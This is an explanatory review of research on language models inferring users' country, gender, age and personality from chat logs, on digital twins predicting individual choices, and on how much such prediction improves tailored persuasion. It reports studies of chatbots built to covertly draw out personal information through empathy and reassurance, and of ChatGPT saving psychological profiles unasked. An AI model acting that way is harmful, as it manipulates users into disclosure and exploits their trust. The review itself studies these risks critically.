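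The same model then read the remaining messages of each of the 1,057 users and predicted their country, gender and age bracket, writing a short explanation before each answer. It did this 20 times per trait, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding 5% each time. The table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer (India, male and 25 to 34). It also gives weighted F1 scores for Llama and for a conventional classifier that used word counts, writing style and topics.

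| Trait | Accuracy, first 5% of history | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy of most common answer | F1, Llama | F1, conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 59% | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gender | 73% | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Age bracket | 43% | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The language model was clearly most successful at inferring country. Its F1 of 0.76 for gender is less impressive than it seems, since guessing that everyone was a man would have been right 66% of the time. For age, it barely beat the conventional classifier, although that classifier had the advantage of training on other participants' ages.

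Some of the country result may also come from clues that a stricter filter would have removed. The paper's introduction describes removing place names and other named entities, but its methods section describes using them only for an audit. Many Brazilians were identifiable because the filter left their Portuguese intact.

Among users whose country or gender the model got right and kept getting right, it needed a median of 5% of their history, the smallest portion tested. For age, the median was 70%. The speed on gender is partly an artefact, because a model that assumed everyone was a man would be right about every man from the first message and keep being right. The model needed an average of 21% of the history for men and 37% for women. More text didn't always improve accuracy. For Brazilians, accuracy was 94% with the first quarter of their history and 81% with all of it.

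The mistakes followed stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it inferred that users were male from technical topics, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English and young from modern interests. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its guess, but the errors fit the same pattern. The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Of about 200 wrong guesses about country, 113 were the United States or Britain, where none of the participants lived.

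These errors would matter to advertisers as well as to the people misread. A Nigerian woman who uses ChatGPT to write code could get ads meant for American men. The model's average accuracy would still look respectable, because it does well on people who fit its assumptions.

The researchers also collected Google and YouTube histories from 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Some of these differences were very small. Google's F1 for gender was 0.90 and ChatGPT's was 0.88, which amounts to about three more women correctly identified in a group with only 38 women. No source predicted voting preference well, with a best F1 of 0.52. Chats seem about as useful as searches for inferring personal traits, though each works better for different traits.

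The findings above cover only the personal information that gets through a filter. A company that runs a chatbot can read the unfiltered messages, and Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of them. Much of it concerned work, education and habits, and half of the users had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. If the nurse has asked her chatbot to plan meals around her late shifts, it doesn't have to infer from her choice of recipes that she works late.

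### Personality is much harder

Personality research mostly measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain, who also took a standard personality test. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each trait. The model identified the traits with up to 61% accuracy, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, May 2026).

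With three equally common classes, random guessing is right 33% of the time, so 61% would be a substantial improvement. If one class is much more common than the others, the improvement could be small. 61% is also the best result, not the typical one. Cögendez and colleagues claim accuracy better than random "in multiple cases". Their most striking example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline, in relative terms, in chats about relationships and personal reflection. From a baseline of 33%, that increase would bring accuracy to only 48%.

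The results suggest that the kind of conversation affects accuracy, which makes sense, since people reveal more about themselves when discussing a break-up than when fixing a spreadsheet. According to Desmarais, the model was also more accurate with longer histories. It was best at inferring agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness.

A model can appear to judge someone's personality accurately without learning anything from what that person wrote. To test for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked each model to complete a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts would. They then asked the same models to complete the test without any posts.

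GPT-4's average error on openness, scored from 1 to 5, was 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two of the small models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without posts, less than GPT-4 with them. Posts helped much more in a few cases. For example, Llama's average error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, though only because its default answers were so poor.

GPT-4's error also varied widely between users, from about 0.2 points for the most open quarter to about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in this sample scored high on openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will do well on average but badly on anyone who isn't. For other traits and models too, predictions were often tolerable for people near the middle and poor for people at one or both ends. This is a serious problem for tailoring, because a standard message is most likely to be a bad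 fit for people with unusual traits.

Even the main benchmark in this study was fairly lenient. It drew a random score for each person from the spread of scores in a large earlier survey. For bell-shaped scores, a random draw misses by about 41% more on average than guessing the mean for everyone, because the guesses vary as well as the scores. So beating this benchmark is weak evidence that a model has understood anyone. Giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce their errors either, unlike in the ChatGPT study.

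In a separate test, the researchers gave the models each person's true trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 then answered the questionnaire fairly consistently, especially on extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that it can answer as an extravert would but has difficulty telling from someone's posts whether they are one.

Other studies are mixed. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) found no combination of model and instructions that was consistently reliable at judging whether people were high or low on a trait. It also reviews earlier work, including a Czech study of 155 people who each wrote four short letters. The writers' partners and outside readers judged their personalities better than GPT-4, which often answered "high" and rarely "low". *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three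 newer models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and stressed how limited the models still were. By contrast, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues) found that commercial models' ratings of people's written narratives converged with self-reports. People who write about their own lives at a researcher's request probably provide better material than people asking a chatbot for help.

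Demographics are easier to infer than personality, for several reasons. Someone's country leaves direct traces in their language, currency, exams and public holidays, and a single clue can be enough to identify it. Conscientiousness is harder to infer because almost nothing a person types is conclusive. A careful request for a revision timetable, for example, might come from an organised student or from one who has left everything until the last week. Personality is also a tendency across many situations, and a chat log covers only those in which someone chose to use a chatbot.

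Trait scores are also less exact than facts such as a person's country, because each score is one questionnaire's estimate and includes some random error. If 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, even perfect predictions of their personalities would correlate with the scores at only about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. Very short questionnaires, such as the ten-question one that Zhu and colleagues used, tend to have more random error. But error of this size can't explain why so many correlations are near 0.3.

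Models don't seem to adjust for any of this. In a small pilot study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026), 15 Japanese users asked GPT-5.2 to profile them based on their conversations and to answer "Not applicable" where it couldn't tell. It declined to infer gender for six users and place of origin for seven, but it described everyone's personality.

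### Chatbots that draw people out

A chatbot can infer personality more accurately when it is instructed to draw out relevant information. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters and colleagues (2024) varied the instructions given to a GPT-4 chatbot. Its guesses correlated with people's own personality scores at 0.44 on average when it was told to bring out information about personality, and at 0.22 when the instructions put more emphasis on natural conversation. It did markedly worse when it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant.

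In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, on subjects such as a recent mistake or a favour someone had asked of them. They found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between the chatbot's personality profiles and those from a questionnaire. With only 33 participants, these figures are rough (the 0.38 is compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.64). Participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the two agreed only moderately. Since a profile can feel right without being very precise, we should be cautious about pilots like Seki's, in which users judged the accuracy of the guesses themselves.

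These participants knew, or could easily guess, the conversation's purpose. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots with a hidden purpose in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. The team, based mainly at King's College London, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four conversation styles. An ordinary chatbot served as the control. Another asked openly for personal information at every turn, and a third answered the user's question before asking. In the last style, called reciprocal, the chatbot also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users that it wouldn't judge them.

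The chatbots designed to extract information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary one. The reciprocal style was the most effective at collecting data without alarming people, who saw it as almost as safe as the ordinary chatbot in many respects. Larger models also seemed to obtain more, with little change in how people felt about them. The trial didn't test whether a fuller profile made anyone easier to persuade. But it makes the poor results on passive chat logs less reassuring, because a company can design its chatbot to draw out information that ordinary conversations don't reveal.

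### Profiles that nobody asked for

Some chatbots already store what they infer about users. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study, led by Abhisek Dash, of records that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained under European data protection law. The records contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user hadn't said so and might have been choosing music for someone else. OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected their data.

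Users can see saved memories and switch them off, but a language model may also represent its user in the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. In the 2024 paper "Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI", Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read a user's likely age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of an open Llama 2 chat model. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also altered the activity directly. The model's answers changed as if it were talking to a different kind of user.

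The probes were trained on artificial conversations, where personal attributes may be easier to detect than in real ones. Still, the result raises the possibility that a chatbot with the same instructions for everyone already adapts its answers to a guess about each user. That guess may be based on the stereotypes that Zaman and Garimella found.

### One person and a large audience

A correlation of 0.29, or even the 0.44 achieved by the chatbot set up to find out users' traits, is too low to justify decisions about an individual, such as hiring, diagnosis or lending. If trait scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.29 will correctly pick the more extraverted of two strangers about 59% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. At 0.44, this rises to about 65%.

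The same accuracy can be useful to someone choosing an audience. Suppose an advertiser ranks a million people by predicted extraversion, at a correlation of 0.29, and picks the top 100,000. About 70% of them will be more extraverted than average, compared with 50% of a random group. The other 30% get an ad that suits them badly, which costs the advertiser very little. According to Desmarais, Cögendez and her colleagues similarly considered the risks quite small for individuals but major at large scale. How much the advertiser gains from the better audience depends on whether extraverts respond differently to the ad.

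Demographic guesses can be accurate enough to act on for an individual if the system is selective. When Llama named Pakistan as a user's country, it was right 98% of the time, though it identified only 53% of the Pakistani users. A seller could target only people whose traits the model predicts with high confidence, but a border agency or bank that treated every guess as fact would wrong many people.

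Most of the weak results on personality come from GPT-4 or much smaller models, so they may understate what newer systems can do. Researchers could test this by giving current models the complete chat histories of a few thousand people who had taken a long personality questionnaire twice, to measure test-retest consistency. Each model should also guess without the chats, and the researchers should report errors separately for people with unusual scores. If accuracy kept rising with longer histories and held up for those people, that would support the premise that models can tailor persuasion to someone's psychology with little effort. If guesses made without the chats were nearly as good as those made with them, ordinary conversations probably don't contain enough information about personality, and a persuader would have to draw it out.

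## How accurately models predict an individual's choices

A persuader without a reliable personality profile might still be able to predict what someone will do. The best-known evidence comes from digital twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, which reached 85% normalised accuracy. But when a team based mainly at Columbia University tested twins of another group of Americans on 164 new outcomes, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented, at 0.20 on average. If answers follow a bell curve, comparing the twins of two people at that correlation would correctly identify which person gives the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

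Both figures can be right. The two teams scored their twins in different ways, and they also asked them different kinds of question.

### How researchers build and score a twin

The interviews for the first study followed a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of American life, so the researchers couldn't slant the interview towards their own test. An AI interviewer asked 99 scripted questions, on subjects from childhood to policing, and added its own follow-ups. The average participant said about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey about politics, religion, work and family. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

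The researchers made each twin by putting the person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt. The 85% comes from the 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o. The latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and scored the twins on the other 150. An answer counted as right only if the twin picked the same option as the person.

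The second study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), built its twins from questionnaires. Participants had already spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, including some classic psychology experiments. To make each twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions.

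Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by a sixth of the scale, so it scores 0.833. Their correlation measure shows, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

### Why 85% and 0.20 can both be right

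Normalised accuracy can be high even when a model uses no information about the individual. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 70 of them say yes. Two weeks later, 81 of the 100 repeat their answer. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 70% of the time. Dividing that by the 81% repeat rate gives a normalised accuracy of 86%, even though the model can't identify who will say no.

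The survey results have a milder form of the same problem. The table gives raw and normalised accuracy for several kinds of prediction in the latest version of the interview study, where participants' test-retest consistency was 79.5%.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
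| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Someone who ignored the individual and always gave the most popular answer would have a normalised accuracy of 75%. It is therefore more informative to ask how much of the distance between that guess and people's own consistency a twin covers:

(accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) ÷ (test-retest consistency − accuracy of the most common answer)

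For the interview twins this is 10.1/20.2, or 50%. Adding each person's other survey answers raises it to 67%. Both results reflect real knowledge of individuals, but they amount to about 10 to 14 extra correct answers in every 100. Decision trees, a much older technology, can do about as well with suitable data. When trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, they reached 72.6% using only demographics and survey answers.

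"Correlation" can also be measured either across statements for one person or across people for one statement. Suppose the nurse and her neighbour rate "My family matters to me", "I enjoy cooking" and "I would like to eat insects" from 1 to 7. The nurse answers 7, 5 and 1, and the neighbour answers 6, 3 and 2. A model that predicts 7, 4 and 1 for everyone has a correlation above 0.95 with each of them across the three statements, because nearly everyone rates family high and eating insects low. But its predictions don't show which woman is keener on cooking.

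The personality results in the interview study use this kind of correlation, calculated across the five traits for each person. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as guessing the sample average for everyone. These correlations therefore cannot be compared with the 0.29 for personality inferred from Facebook posts, which was calculated across people.

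In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation on the 500-question dataset, using several newer models. Correlations across questions for one person were medium to large. Correlations across people for one question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would give.

But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. On survey questions with ranked answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between people and their best twins, which is far above 0.20. People's own answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76. A stronger model alone probably doesn't account for the gap, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any setup was 0.23.

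The kind of question seems to matter more. Interviews about someone's life often contain the answers to a survey about that life, even after researchers remove the duplicate questions. Park and colleagues used a model to check the transcripts of 200 participants and found that the interview stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. For example, someone who mentions receiving disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. The interview twins still beat the demographic twins by about five points on questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor clearly implied.

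The economic games are the clearest sign that success depends on the question, because they involved the same people and twins as the survey. In one game, participants decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. The hours of personal information that had helped so much with the survey did not improve predictions of the games. The model that checked the transcripts found a basis for inferring someone's play in only 5.5% of cases.

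### Twins that match the crowd and miss the person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, and tests AI twins of these people on answers that were held back. Using GPT-4.1-mini, the twins were 71.7% accurate on 17 tasks. People's own answers were 81.7% consistent when they were retested, which gives the twins a normalised accuracy of 88%. Random answers would have scored 59.2%, because the measure also gives credit for near misses. Changing the model, the format or the instructions made little difference.

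That first test didn't compare the twins with twins given less personal data. Peng and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, made that comparison in their 19 new studies. Twins with all 500 answers scored 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. So nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from predicting how people respond in general.

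Personal data did help the twins rank people. The average correlation was 0.08 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with all the personal data. The correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. A company could use that ordering to choose whom to contact, though a correlation of 0.197 makes it a weak guide.

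The twins also stayed too close to the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that their more detailed twins stayed less close to the default, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with a generic twin 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with the generic twin than with the person.

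Some of the worst errors came from twins giving more rational or better-informed answers than the people they modelled. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their twins did. In a task where the best strategy is to bet on the likelier outcome every time, all the twins chose that strategy, compared with about 30% of people. Nearly all the twins also gave the exact number of African countries in the United Nations. Zhang and Ma repeated the vaccine question with newer models and report refusal rates from 0.2% to 9.4%. A manipulator hoping to exploit lapses of judgement would need to predict the kind of choice that these twins get wrong.

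Twins can also reproduce an experiment's average result without predicting how individuals differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (September 2026) examined 12 comparisons from the 500-question dataset in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* In one of them, participants chose between a safe and a risky option after reading about either potential gains or potential losses. The wording shifted people's preferences by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, a fairly close match. But among people who had read the same version, the correlation between their preferences and their twins' was 0.003.

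The median across the comparisons was 0.028. The researchers also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. That would have required a correlation of about 0.32, and the highest they found was 0.26. These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the tasks used a single answer from each person, which is a noisy measure. But correlations were still low in a test designed to favour the twins. Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, so a person's party was directly relevant. GPT-5.4, the best of six models at telling individuals apart, reached an average correlation of 0.22.

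### Centaur and its critics

A model can also predict someone's next choice from the choices they have just made, without a life story or a questionnaire. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to do this, using text transcripts of each participant's session. The data covered 60,092 participants, who made almost 10.7 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and gradually learns which pays better. Centaur receives the instructions and the person's choices so far, then gives a probability for each option the person might pick next.

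The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is −ln(p) averaged over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the option the person picked, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

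Centaur also kept its lead on some tasks that weren't in its training data. One, from an earlier study by other researchers, replaced the usual story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another existing task added a third slot machine to a two-machine game Centaur had trained on. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning questions, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training.

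Centaur makes these predictions about strangers, but only within a session that is already under way. They don't show that it could use the nurse's life history to forecast what she will buy next month. When Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest the cause might be the older Llama model it is built on or the way they formatted the data. Another possible reason is that Centaur learned how people tend to behave in laboratory tasks, which helps little in telling two people apart before either has made a choice.

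Most of the criticism concerns the claim that Centaur is a model of the human mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour without explaining the mental processes behind it. In their view, it could fit patterns that no human memory would show, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They also object that Centaur worked from written versions of the experiments, while the participants often saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure. Nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they would behave the same way. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that Binz and his co-authors toned down their claims when the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

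In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) also object that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a model works as people do. They tested whether Centaur needed its special training. On a well-known learning task, other language models without that training came close to Centaur's fit once they were given a description of the task's structure, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

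An advertiser doesn't need a theory of the mind, so the philosophical objection doesn't by itself make Centaur less useful for steering. If Da Pelo and colleagues are right, ordinary language models may already have some of the same ability. The practical worry is that a model that has learned the patterns in familiar tasks may fail in an unfamiliar one, and a persuader who tries something new creates an unfamiliar situation. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly argued that efficient steering requires good predictions in unusual conditions.

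### What limits prediction

People's inconsistency is the easiest limit to measure. Participants in the interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, and they would probably change more over several years. But inconsistency can't explain the failure on the economic games. People's choices differed by only 0.21 on average between the two sessions, so a twin could have done better than 0.28. Inconsistency is also unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.20 in the 19 studies. If the answers there were as stable as the ranked survey answers, which had a retest correlation of 0.76, a perfect measure of each person's stable view would still correlate with their answers at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.76).

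Missing data more plausibly explains those failures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from social and economic survey data, stresses that no set of inputs fully captures a person. Collecting more of the same kind of data may not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Someone with access to a chatbot's logs may therefore need far less than two hours of conversation to learn most of what a person's conversations can reveal. Further gains in accuracy may depend on things people rarely mention, such as how they behave when money is at stake or nobody is watching.

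Chance accounts for some of the remaining error. The nurse may skip her usual order because a colleague brought in a lasagne, which no record of her past would contain. A forecaster can't easily tell chance from unrecorded facts, since an event that looks random to the forecaster may have an obvious cause for the person concerned. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used years of detailed data on thousands of families to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions, and the best entries barely beat a simple model with four variables.

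### Which choices are predictable

Habits are probably the easiest to predict. One participant told the interviewer, "I usually vote in every election", so that person almost certainly voted in 2016. Participants stated or implied in their interviews the answers to about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour, compared with about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. Repeated choices are also promising because past choices are good evidence of later ones, as Centaur shows within a single session. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to their twins, and cite earlier work in which records of everyday computer use helped a model predict what people did later.

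Choices tied to identity are more predictable when the question is directly about that identity, as in the test with Democrats and Republicans. A political subject alone doesn't make choices more predictable, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in politics than in other areas. They also found lower correlations on questions where one answer would make a person look good.

Unfamiliar choices are the hardest to predict, especially when they depend on the situation or on the person making a mistake. A model might forecast the nurse's next meal-kit order very well from her last five. It is much harder to predict whether she would lend a stranger money, fall for a misleading discount or switch to a company she has never heard of.

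To find out how accurately digital twins can predict a person's choices, researchers would need to test both kinds of twin on the same people. Several thousand participants could give an interview, answer the 500 questions and share their chat and purchase records. Researchers would then register forecasts of survey answers and of real purchases, donations and votes over the following year, each with a probability. The twins would have to beat the most common choice, the person's own last choice in the same situation, a forecast from demographics and a simple statistical model. Researchers should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar choices separately. If the twins won only where the person had already revealed the answer or made the same choice before, the 85% would mostly reflect repetition of recorded information. A clear win on unfamiliar choices with real money at stake would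 be evidence that a digital twin can predict choices that aren't already in the person's records, which nobody has yet shown.

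## How much better prediction can improve persuasion

A persuader with several messages has to guess which will work best on a given person. To choose an ad for the nurse, a model has to predict how her response to one ad differs from her response to another, not just whether she will order a meal kit. Fairly simple statistics show how much such predictions can improve persuasion.

### A formula for the tailoring gain

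Suppose a company has K ads, and each raises orders by the same number of points on average. Different ads suit different people, so each person's response to each ad deviates from that average. Assume that the deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a person's deviation for one ad is independent of their deviation for another.

The company can't see these deviations, but it has a model whose predictions correlate with them at ρ. Put the predictions on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the model predicts z for an ad, the best estimate of the person's true deviation is ρσz, so a weak model's predictions deserve heavy discounting. The company shows everyone the ad with their highest z. Write m(K) for the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.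 Then:

tailoring gain = ρ × σ × m(K)

All the ads are equally good on average, so any improvement on that average must come from tailoring. Personnel psychologists have long studied the similar problem of matching people to jobs. In *Efficiency of Classification as a Function of Number of Jobs*, Brogden (1959) related the benefit of matching to the number of jobs and the validity of the performance estimates.

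Say the company has five meal-kit ads, which stress price, speed, health, less waste and pleasing children. Each raises orders by 5 points on average, and σ is 3 points. With perfect predictions, the average effect would rise from 5 points to 8.5, a tailoring gain of 3.5. With a ρ of 0.2, the gain would be 0.7 points, and the model would pick a customer's best ad about 27% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

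AI makes it cheap to write more ads, but m(K) grows slowly. Increasing the number of ads from five to 1,000 would raise the gain only from 0.7 points to 1.9. Writing ads that differ more in whom they appeal to might help more, because that would increase σ, and doubling σ doubles the gain.

A company that predicts responses to ads from personality relies on two weak correlations. Suppose its guess about a trait correlates with the true trait at 0.4, and the trait correlates with the response to an ad at 0.3. If the guess carries no other information about the response, the correlations multiply to give a ρ of 0.12, and the gain with five ads is 0.4 points. Measuring the traits perfectly would raise the gain to only about 1 point, because the traits themselves only weakly predict the response. A guess based on someone's chats might carry other information, for instance that they are short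 of money, and then ρ could be higher than 0.12.

Even the 0.4-point gain assumes that each ad appeals to a different trait. If all five predictions depended only on extraversion, the gain could not exceed about 0.3 points, however many ads the company had.

Theory does not reliably predict which messages work best on people with a given trait. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) tested techniques such as moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the audience's own values. The expected differences between groups appeared on some issues but not others. A persuader would therefore need to measure how people with different traits respond to messages on each new issue, instead of assuming it.

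### When the assumptions fail

Real messages usually differ in how persuasive they are. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Ads were often 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average, and standard theories about tone, emotion or messenger did little to help predict which ads would do better. Campaigners' instincts may not be much better at predicting this. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that people are bad at discounting their own reaction to an ad when they judge how it will affect people unlike them.

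Unequal messages reduce the tailoring gain, because a company can get part of the benefit by finding the best ad and showing it to everyone. If the ads' average effects have a standard deviation of s, the best of K ads beats an average one by s × m(K). A company that also tailors chooses on the general and the personal differences together, and their combined standard deviation is √(s² + ρ²σ²). The extra gain from tailoring is therefore:

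(√(s² + ρ²σ²) − s) × m(K)

The table applies this to the three sets of ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. The first two columns of figures are their estimates, in percentage points of immediate vote choice. The last two are calculations for a campaign with five ads, assuming that it knows their average effects exactly and that ρ is 0.2 and σ is 3, as before.

| Ads | Average effect | Standard deviation between ads | Gain from using the best ad for everyone | Further gain from tailoring |
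|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Testing would be worth about 13 times as much as tailoring for the 2018 ads. The presidential ads differed less in how persuasive they were, so tailoring would be worth slightly more than testing for them. Comparing tailored messages with randomly chosen ones is therefore a poor way to measure the gain from tailoring, unless the messages are about equally persuasive.

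The formula also assumes that a person's responses to different messages are unrelated, but someone who is open to one meal-kit ad is probably open to the others. If both the responses and the predictions of them have a correlation of c between ads, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

That shared part of the response helps a company choose an audience, though not an ad. Suppose the company can afford to reach only a tenth of its customers, and its model predicts their general responsiveness with a ρ of 0.2 and a σ of 3. Picking the tenth with the highest predictions would add about 1.1 points to the average effect on those it reaches.

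Finally, the formula describes a single choice. A system that watches how someone reacts can improve its predictions as it goes, which raises ρ.

### How much do responses vary?

Nobody can measure σ directly, because a single person's response can't be observed. A simple trial would show the same 5-point rise in orders whether an ad raised everyone's chance of ordering by 5 points or changed the decision of one customer in 20 and had no effect on the rest. In the first case σ is zero, and in the second it is about 22 points.

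Experiments can measure only how much the average effect differs between groups. This limitation matters less than it seems, because a persuader can't use variation that nobody can predict. The gain depends only on the product ρσ, the standard deviation of the part of the response that a model can predict.

Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, with 34,000 people and 49 real ads. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch one or two campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. The campaign ads shifted voting intentions by an average of 0.7 points. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 2 points across experiments, and still about 2 points when the researchers also split people by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. The researchers couldn't rule out that all the true effects on voting were equal.

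These results leave little room for large gains from knowing someone's party or state. For how favourably people viewed a candidate, however, the test did reject equal effects, and the standard deviation of the effects rose from 0.07 to 0.15 when the researchers split people into groups. That is tiny on a five-point scale, but it is three times the average effect of 0.05, so tailoring could in principle make a large proportional difference to a very weak ad. Part of the variation came from Democrats, who responded more strongly to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones. Republicans showed no such pattern.

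Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because they spent their budget on many short surveys. Other characteristics may matter too. *Sensed but Not Told* cites an experiment with deceptive AI-written arguments whose effect depended on people's earlier position and knowledge of the topic.

Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues directly tested the value of targeting in 2022, in experiments that MIT News described. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads for it. The policies were a universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. They used the results to train a model to match ads to people. Then they randomly assigned more than 5,000 other people to see the basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the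 model chose for them.

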